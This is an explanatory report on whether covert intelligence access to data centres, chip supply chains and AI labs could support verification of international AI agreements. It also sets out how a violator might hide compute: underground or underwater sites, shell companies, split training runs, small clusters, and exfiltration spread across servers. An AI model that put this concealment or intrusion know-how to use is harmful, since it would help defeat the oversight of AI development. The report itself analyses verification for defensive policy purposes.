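# Covert access by intelligence agencies to the world's AI computing, and how far AI oversight can rely on it

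## What covert access means and what an overseer needs to know

Covert access to AI computing means obtaining information from data centres, networks or people without the consent or knowledge of whoever controls them. Intelligence agencies photograph buildings from orbit, break into networks, tamper with hardware and recruit insiders. Could a government use these methods to learn what AI systems anyone in the world is building, including in secret military laboratories, and should anyone plan on it? Since 2024, several proposals for international limits on AI have given intelligence agencies a role in detecting violations, usually in a few paragraphs with little about how often the agencies would succeed.

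Spying on advanced AI development has some chance of working because the development takes up a lot of space. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model, as opposed to inference, which uses a finished one. It produces the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights fit on a few disks, but producing them takes buildings full of machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, counts AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It adds that by early 2025 the frontier, meaning work on the most capable models, was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips.

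Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. It ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Oversight means knowing what AI is under development well enough, and early enough, to act. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a party keeps to agreed rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says verification should give "early and reliable" warning of violations. Early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable means that a violation is very likely to come to light. This demanding standard applies to spying as much as to inspections.

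### Who collects what

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, which means intercepted communications and, in the broad sense of the term, material taken by hacking foreign computers. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main collector of human intelligence, which comes from people. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, defines espionage as case officers collecting secret information from foreign agents, and distinguishes it from covert action, in which an agency tries to change events. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses images from satellites and aircraft. Britain's GCHQ does roughly the NSA's job.

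China's Ministry of State Security recruits agents abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and runs hacking operations, often with private contractors. In November 2026 Mint reported one European agency's estimate that around 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state. The same article described sloppy tradecraft that has led to scores of arrests, so the headcount is a poor guide to results.

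Western officials quoted there think China is mostly seeking technology it can use. Using the same access for oversight would be harder, because an agency benefits from stealing even one good chip design, while an overseer who has found nine laboratories out of ten may have missed the one that matters. A missed project is a *false negative*, and a report of a project that does not exist is a *false positive*.

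### Five things an overseer may want to know

An overseer may want to know whether a site exists, where it is, what is running on it, how capable the resulting model is, and what its owners intend. Evidence that a site exists may not show where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a covert project might leave a substantial money trail through purchases of chips and other data centre components. This trail could show that somebody is assembling a large cluster, but not which building it is in.

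Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site and where their knowledge stops. *Huawei Horinger*, a page that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025. Epoch's analysts inferred that this building was running from its completed structure and the coloured traces of motion that its cooling-tower fans left in the satellite image. A second building was running by May 2026, with cars parked out front, and a third by August. The analysts now estimate that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. To make those estimates, they combined the images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what they knew about the supply of Huawei's chips.

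All this evidence could be gathered without Huawei's permission. It shows that the site exists, where it is to within metres, and when it grew. It doesn't show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' queries, or how capable a model trained there would be. A military satellite would take a sharper picture of the same fans, but that wouldn't answer either question.

Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining its use a "large leap". An overseer can't safely assume that every big AI site is a frontier laboratory, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026).

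To learn what is running, a spy needs access to the software, the network traffic or the staff. A model's capabilities are harder still to learn, because they usually show only when someone tests the model, which requires a copy of the weights or a way to query it. Test results from inside the laboratory would be the next best evidence. Intentions have to be learned from people and their documents. Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals that cover hidden sites, the true use of known sites and the properties of the models, but not intentions. That makes sense for a treaty with technical rules, but a government worried about a rival's secret military programme would probably care a good deal about intentions.

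### Watching rivals and supervising laboratories at home

People often confuse two tasks of oversight, finding out what other countries are doing and supervising the companies and laboratories in one's own. Baker and colleagues note that verification serves both international agreements and domestic regulation, but the tools for each differ a great deal.

At home, a government can legally require developers to report their training runs, send inspectors and protect whistleblowers. A company may still lie, but the government can use courts and police to enforce its demands. Abroad, the host government may itself be hiding training runs. Chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users could then all work together against the checker. Several of the computer security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this was unlike the threats they usually plan for.

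Which task is bigger depends on where the compute is. In the latest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to calculate that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* looked instead at computing clusters in May 2025 and gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. According to Mint, a United Nations report of July 2026 had the same split for the top 500 AI supercomputers. China's share by ownership is smaller, just over 5% at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Companies can also rent chips in another country over the internet, so a machine's location does not show who is using it.

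The imbalance is even greater among the largest sites. In Epoch AI's directory of 96 AI data centres, the five with the most compute are all American. Colossus 2 in Memphis leads with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger has about 7% of that. The directory would miss a well-hidden site, but it would take almost ninety hidden sites with Horinger's power capacity to match the combined capacity of the 96 listed.

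Much of the world's frontier compute is in the United States, where the law limits what the NSA may collect but the government can use ordinary regulation. For Britain, China and every other country, most of it is abroad. Covert access by the NSA is therefore mainly relevant to compute outside the United States, which is the smaller part of the problem.

### Methods that need permission and methods that do not

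Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three categories by whose cooperation each method requires. For each method, they give an example of how a determined cheat might evade it.

| Category | Whose cooperation it needs | Methods | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody's | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, a data centre inside a power plant, shell companies, locally made chips |
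| Access-dependent | The suspected country's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware, doctored logs, work moved to an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip makers and the countries that host them | Tracking the location of chips, chips that report forbidden uses | Modified chips or firmware, false locations, training spread over many sites |

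*National technical means* is an arms control term for a state's own tools, mainly satellites, for monitoring another state without entering its territory. Treaties from SALT I to New START authorise these tools and forbid the parties to interfere with them, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to customs records and whistleblowers.

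Covert intrusion is done without permission, so by that test it counts as a national technical means. Yet Wasil and colleagues barely include it in their list of these means. In their list, energy monitoring may draw on grid data "obtained via espionage", but no other spying appears, such as hacking into a laboratory or paying an agent. The omission is odd because they themselves say that national technical means are weak against software violations and concerted concealment, and an intruder in the network or an agent on the staff might see the software. Intrusion also lacks the legal protection that satellites have had. The treaty clauses protect observation from outside, but no arms control treaty obliges a state to leave a foreign agent or spyware in place.

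Baker and colleagues rank the methods differently. They count national intelligence activities, including human, cyber and signals intelligence, as one of six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. They treat satellite images as a supplement, along with other methods that are too limited in scope or too easy to evade. They say that intelligence has a long precedent and that a state can do it alone, but that it is more adversarial, its findings are hard for third parties to check, and its effectiveness is unclear. The doubt about effectiveness is a large reservation, because a layer that could in theory cover every question may cover few of them in a given laboratory, and unclassified research offers little evidence about which ones.

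### Three degrees of reliance

An argument that spying "works" may be sound for an oversight system that relies lightly on covert access but wrong for one that relies on it heavily.

The heaviest form of reliance is to make covert access the sole basis of a judgement. A government decides that a rival has, or has not, built a dangerous system because its spies say so, and it has no other source to correct a mistake in either direction. Any government without an agreement on inspections is in roughly this position when it assesses a rival's secret laboratories, although it sounds reckless as a design. Countries with weak agencies would have to rely on other countries' agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country might trust the Americans to watch the Chinese and the Chinese to watch the Americans, because each has its own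 interest in doing so.

Covert access can also prompt other checks. The intelligence then only has to justify an inquiry, which inspectors or diplomats carry out. Baker and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar role for AI, in which agencies might notice, for instance, that researchers in a rival country have changed their behaviour in a way that suggests a secret project. Its nuclear example is Operation Outside the Box, the Israeli strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007. That example fits the role poorly, because Israel bombed the building months before the IAEA received the intelligence about it, and it shows that a state may act on its intelligence without waiting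 for an inspection.

How few chips an overseer must be able to detect depends on the rule being enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would search for chips together, alongside mandatory reporting, power monitoring and inspections. Seventeen chips fit in a cupboard and satellites can't pick them out, so finding them would depend on paperwork, informants and spies.

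The lightest use of covert access is to check what a company or state declares against what an agency can see for itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* made this kind of comparison from open sources for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and activity on the ground. Building projects often run late, so a mismatch need not mean deceit, but an overseer can use it to decide where to ask questions.

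A cross-check needs a declaration, so it can't be used on a hidden site. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick the violation least likely to be caught, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Good checks on declared data centres would therefore tend to push a determined violator towards undeclared ones, where the overseer has only the alarm.

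## Finding hidden data centres from outside

An agency can't break into a data centre or recruit someone who works there until it knows the data centre exists. If the owner hasn't declared it, the agency has to start with indirect evidence, such as chip purchases, construction, electricity use and heat. A large cluster draws electricity day and night and turns nearly all of it into heat.

The strength of these traces depends mostly on how much power the data centre uses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Servers and network switches bring the total to about 150 megawatts, and denser chips could raise it to 200. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, or 10 megawatts for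 10,000.

Real sites fall on both sides of that figure. Counting only the computing equipment, Epoch AI's estimates imply 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and about 1.27 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that one Google site in Nebraska will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028, when it would use 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A search method that works down to 10 megawatts would therefore detect a cluster of 8,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's efficiency but could miss one of 20,000 at the efficiency projected for Omaha.

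### Satellite images of cooling equipment

Epoch AI has the best-documented public method. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts start from news, company announcements, other databases and social media, which often give only a town or county. They then search satellite images of the area for a large building with cooling units (boxes with fans on top), rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses can be just as big, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that they usually have only trucks and loading areas around the edges. The main equipment is visible in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller.

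Epoch's analysts estimate a data centre's power from its cooling fans. They fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove based on the number and size of its fans. They multiply the result by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. At Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Estimating the number of chips from the power is less reliable, because the analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

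Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips run hotter, but a builder trying to avoid notice might use it anyway.

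Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres opened with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the database covered more than 60 sites and about 27% of the world's AI compute. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with sharper satellites and more analysts could presumably cover more.

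Coverage is a poor guide to how well the method would find a hidden site, though, because most of the listed sites had left a public trail before anyone looked at an image. For example, the analysts had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they had only one county to search. They do sometimes find a site without a tip. They came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, but both were near a place they already knew about.

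Coverage is also thin in China, where an American overseer would most want it. Only three of the 60 largest sites in Liang's report were Chinese. In a report that SpaceNews covered in 2025, the private intelligence firm Strider Technologies counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced. Many of those may be small or unbuilt, so the two counts don't contradict each other, but Epoch's list clearly doesn't include all of China's AI data centres.

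### How small a site can be before it blends in

Without a tip, an agency would have to search images of every sizeable building in a country, a task suited to software. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

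Four misses are too few to establish a threshold. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to work anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of large data centres would have about a one in 18 chance of finding them all. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on this single analysis.

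False positives also matter in a nationwide search. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, and analysts would have to clear each one by other means.

Cooling gives a better reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat, and at that scale builders use cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd.

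Standard designs for a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents (one megawatt) use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

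| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Operations in five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or chiller plants in large numbers | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a chiller plant, out of proportion to the building | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a container | 10²⁴ |

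The last column relates a cluster's size to the rules an overseer might have to enforce. It assumes the chips run at 40% of an H100's peak, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in several proposed agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the container would reach in about five months. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which a site with 10,000 chips would take four years to reach. Satellites could therefore help a good deal in enforcing the looser limit, but only a little with the stricter one.

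### Infrared heat and electricity use

Infrared images show which equipment is giving off heat. SatVu, a company that sells such images, photographed the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States and said the picture distinguished working chillers and transformers from dormant ones, as Space.com reported in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An overseer could use infrared images to tell a running data centre from an empty shell, or to notice that a site has started up earlier than its owner admits.

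Infrared is much weaker for a search. Teague and colleagues note that the thermal pixels of Landsat-8, a conventional satellite, are 100 metres across. A building of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of one. SatVu's HotSat-2 gets down to 3.5 metres, but a sharper image of a warm roof doesn't show what is warming it. Clouds also leave gaps in the coverage. Drones and aircraft can get much closer, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to work out when a site began operating. But a hostile government can close its airspace to them.

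Electricity records could also help find data centres, because their demand is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at some hours than at others. An analyst with a utility's records could therefore list the large, steady users. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, the list would also include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, big hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the list would include millions of American customers.

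A utility's electricity records can help reveal a hidden data centre, but the utility has to hand them over or somebody has to steal them. They wouldn't show a project with its own power plant. The records are still useful alongside satellite images because the two fail for different reasons. For example, a data centre in a converted warehouse may look ordinary from above but use far more electricity than a warehouse normally would.

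### Sites that somebody has tried to hide

All these results come from sites whose owners had no particular reason to hide them. The obvious choices for a secret project are to go underground or underwater, or to take over an unremarkable building.

Teague and colleagues describe how an owner might hide a data centre underground, by putting the machines in a mine or an excavated cavern, generating power off the grid and passing the digging off as mining or civil works. Satellites might record the excavation without showing its purpose. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration through the rock from a running site's compressors and fans, but somebody has to place them close by. Investigators can therefore use them to confirm a suspected site, but not to search a whole country. The owner can also dampen the vibration.

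Teague and colleagues looked hardest at underwater sites, and their calculation shows how completely heat can vanish. Suppose a 200-megawatt cluster on the seabed is 100 metres wide across the current, and its heat mixes through 10 metres of water. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules. To keep the warming below 0.3 °C, which would be lost among natural variations, the water has to move at

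200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second.

Coastal currents are usually much faster than that. In a calm lake, even a 150-megawatt cluster would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and by more in summer, so a satellite might detect it. Detecting a cluster by sound isn't much easier, because the hum of its transformers carries perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres. Microphones would generally have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

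However, an underwater data centre would be hard to repair, which is a serious drawback for its owner. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions halted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers do many common repairs by hand, such as reseating a connector or cleaning a fibre, and they can't do that in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Building the site would also require a ship that can lay heavy power cables. There are perhaps 20 to 30 of these in the world, and analysts can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site would most likely be discovered during construction or maintenance, and that few cheats would choose one when a mine or an ordinary industrial building is easier.

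A data centre on land may be easier to detect during construction than afterwards. Deliveries, new substations and cleared ground are visible while the work lasts, but a finished site in an existing factory may show little from outside. An overseer who starts watching after the building is complete can see that work only in archived images, if any exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can mostly detect ordinary data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This is a judgement, and they list active concealment among the questions they have under-investigated. Hidden sites could be easier or harder to find than they estimate, since agencies may have methods that open research doesn't describe. Baker and colleagues are similarly doubtful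 about finding well-concealed sites with strong security. They suggest combining aerial and satellite images with inspections of suspect buildings, which require the host's consent.

### Chip sales, customs records and money

An overseer can also count chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the five largest designers have delivered, using their reported revenue, typical prices and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the total among buyers. The number of chips not assigned to any buyer is a rough limit on how many could be hidden.

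Koopmanschap and Barten do this subtraction with Epoch's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (evidently counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and others unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million with no known owner. The largest possible hidden cluster would contain all of those million chips, collected in one place by one secret owner.

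A limit of a million is very loose, because a cluster that size would need about a gigawatt and would be nearly as big as Colossus 2. The subtraction can't rule out anything smaller, so the case against a huge hidden site has to depend on how hard it would be to hide its heat, power and construction.

The limit also covers only chips whose owner is unknown. Epoch's data show who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them, and a government could fill a secret building with chips from a well-known company. The 1.12 million chips in China would be enough for eleven sites of 100,000 each. Most of the rest were easy to trace because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

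Errors in the count can be as large as the remainder. Most of the 90% intervals in the sales data span about a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April the analysts did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. This inflated the category of other owners by around a million H100-equivalents, the size of the largest hidden cluster in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation.

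The stock of chips has also grown since then. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At a steady rate, the stock would have grown from 20.2 million at the end of 2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026. If 5% were still unexplained, that would now be more than 1.6 million.

Customs records can help where chips cross a border, because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The overall estimate for smuggling into China through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Such a mismatch does not show where in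 China the chips ended up, and it does not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside the country. ChinaTalk hopes that the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

Building a data centre also leaves a large financial trail. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If each H100-equivalent uses one kilowatt, a site with 100,000 of them would cost nearly $4 billion, and one with 10,000 nearly $400 million. A cluster of 100 would cost less than $4 million, a routine purchase for a university or a mid-sized company. Baker and colleagues note that records kept by the suppliers of other equipment could also expose a buyer.

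Shell companies are the usual way to hide who is behind a data centre. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that operate under opaque holding companies for as long as possible. One such company, Wildcat LLC, belonged to Meta. If Meta can keep its name off a project in a country with public permits and a curious local press, a defence ministry could probably do so for longer. Renting computing power is another way to avoid detection, because the user never buys any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using financial intelligence to look for rentals and the hiring of researchers.

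### Why small clusters matter

Even an overseer who could find every site above 10 megawatts would miss a lot of AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Barnett estimated from the original papers that the experiments behind about half of the innovations could have been run on no more than 8 H100s. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with less than a tenth of one H100's computing power.

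Eight H100s use about as much electricity as an electric shower. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", and the methods above give no reason to doubt this.

Barnett's count probably understates the compute that research needs. It leaves out failed, unpublished experiments and often the later tests of whether an idea still works in a large model. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail those tests, so a secret project to build a frontier system would need more compute at some point, which would make it easier to find. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has also been roughly doubling every year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. These would still draw only a megawatt, so the building could pass for a hotel.

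The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, according to an estimate that Barnett cites. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A country that couldn't hide a project now might be able to hide an equally capable one by the end of the decade, although frontier systems would be more capable by then.

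A cheat could also split a training run across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, and gives this as one reason to track chips rather than buildings. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, a range in which Clymer's sample had no data centres. An agency that found one site would still have to discover that it was working with the other nineteen, which photographs of its roof would not show.

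## Entering data centres through networks, hardware and shared buildings

To learn what a known data centre is doing, an agency has to get information out of it, such as traffic from its cables, files from its machines or signals from equipment that somebody has tampered with. Leaked documents describe in some detail American and British operations of this kind from more than ten years ago. The public evidence for recent years is mainly accusations by governments that have reasons to exaggerate.

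### Tapping the cables between data centres

In the best-documented case, intelligence agencies tapped the cables between data centres without entering the centres themselves. In October 2013 the Washington Post used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to describe MUSCULAR, a joint project of the NSA and GCHQ. Google and Yahoo kept customers' data at sites on four continents and synchronised it over private fibre-optic cables. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), the Tico Times' reprint of the Post's article, reports that the two agencies copied entire data flows from these cables.

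The agencies could read what they copied because the companies didn't encrypt all the traffic between their own buildings. GCHQ fed the copied data into a store that held three to five days' worth. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal formats, kept what matched its search terms and dropped bulk material such as the output of Google's web crawler. In 30 days around the end of 2012, the NSA sent 181 million records to its headquarters.

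American officials would neither confirm nor deny the project. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency had no authority to enter companies' data centres. The documents described taps on the cables and, as the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) pointed out, didn't say the agency had entered the data centres. They were the agencies' own working papers, which are about the best public evidence of signals intelligence there is.

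A similar tap on an AI company today would probably show much less. Google had started encrypting its links before the Post approached it, and an agency that taps an encrypted cable sees only how much data moves, when, and between which sites. Most of the traffic in a training run never leaves the building. An agency could still use traffic volumes to help expose a cheat's run split among several sites, because those sites have to keep exchanging updates for weeks, but nightly backups also produce regular transfers.

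### Breaking into a site's own network

An agency needs access to the machines to read the files on them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Familiar routes include out-of-date software, stolen passwords and workers' devices. State agencies also use *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

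Intruders then have to keep their access while they search the network for the few machines that matter. They set up several ways back in, so that one changed password doesn't end the operation. An alleged NSA operation against China's National Time Service Center, which generates the country's official time, suggests how long this can take. According to The Hacker News (2025), China's Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA began taking data from employees' phones in March 2022, through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. The ministry said the NSA first used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in April 2023. From August 2023 to June 2024, it allegedly ran 42 specialised tools on the internal networks and tried to reach a high-precision timing system.

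By that account, almost 13 months passed between the phones and the computers, and roughly another four before the main effort started. A training run of several months could begin and end in that time. An overseer who wants early warning would therefore have to break into laboratories before anything suspicious happened, including many that are doing nothing wrong.

Intruders also have to get data out unnoticed. In *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, Yee reported for CNN that a seller claimed to have taken more than 10 petabytes from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves over 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The seller said they got in through a remote-access system and copied files for about six months. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, said the thief had spread the transfers over many servers, so no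 single flow looked large.

Ten petabytes in six months averages about 640 megabytes a second. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, and at that rate copying out a terabyte would take 26 minutes. If the story is true, a thief could have taken a frontier model from this centre without anyone there noticing. CNN couldn't verify the seller's account or where the data came from, although several experts who saw samples thought they were genuine. The 10-petabyte total is the seller's own figure, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

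### What China's accusations are worth

Public evidence about recent American intrusions in China comes mostly from China. Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) noted that the ministry claimed to have proof in its post about the time centre but included none. There is a technical report from China's national computer emergency team. Malagis, a blogger who reviewed it, found plenty of detail on the tools but only a brief mention of how the intruders first got the passwords. China's foreign ministry complained in August 2026 that Washington had never responded.

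An older accusation has more evidence behind it. In September 2022 a Chinese government centre said that Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which specialises in aeronautical and space research. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported the allegation that the unit took control of tens of thousands of network devices and stole over 140 gigabytes of data. A frontier model would take up far more space than that, though 140 gigabytes could hold a great many passwords and documents.

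The researcher Lina Lau later collected the Chinese evidence, which SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* summarises. The intruders used American English keyboards and worked on weekdays, but took Memorial Day and Independence Day off. One of them left a setting unchanged in a script, and the resulting error message exposed the name of a directory that the investigators linked to the NSA unit. Of the 41 tools the investigators found, 23 were about 97% similar to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

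The similarity is good evidence of who wrote the tools but much weaker evidence of who used them, because anybody could use them after the leak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) records that some researchers doubted the accusation for this reason. A careful impostor could also have imitated American working hours and holidays. SentinelOne, whose findings appear in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *China’s Cyber Revenge*, concluded that Chinese accusations against the United States generally lack the technical analysis needed to check them.

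The NSA has probably tried to get into a Chinese university that does defence research, but the accusations reveal little about how often it succeeds, and neither target was an AI laboratory. A more relevant case is NightEagle, a group that the Chinese security firm QiAnXin says it has tracked since 2023. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes an unnamed expert who said that the group targets chip, AI and large-model companies, and that it read important email accounts at one victim for nearly a year. The Hacker News (2025) reported that QiAnXin places the group in North America largely because it worked from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time. In summer those are office hours on the American east coast, but also in much of Latin America.

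Nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often these operations succeed, because the public record is incomplete. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and operations that failed quietly don't become public either.

### What an intruder could see of AI work

An overseer would look for different files than a thief would. In a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs and records each job. A record of a single job that occupied 10,000 H100s for five months would be more useful to an overseer than any satellite picture, because an analyst could use it to estimate how much computation the job used and compare that with an agreed limit. It would also help determine whether the machines were training a model or serving customers, which Epoch AI's images of Horinger couldn't do.

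Saved models would be better still. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a breakdown, which happened about every three hours in Meta's Llama 3 run. Anyone who obtains a copy from late in training can test what the model can do. But the owner guards these files most closely, and copying them amounts to stealing the model.

| Point of access | What it could show | What it would leave open |
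|---|---|---|
| Cables outside the site | Volume and timing of traffic, and which sites exchange it | The contents, if the owner encrypts them |
| Staff phones and email | Plans, names, budgets, complaints | Whether the plans went ahead |
| Job records | Number of chips, start and end of each job | The purpose, if staff use code names |
| Training logs | How fast a model is improving, crashes, restarts | What the finished model can do in practice |
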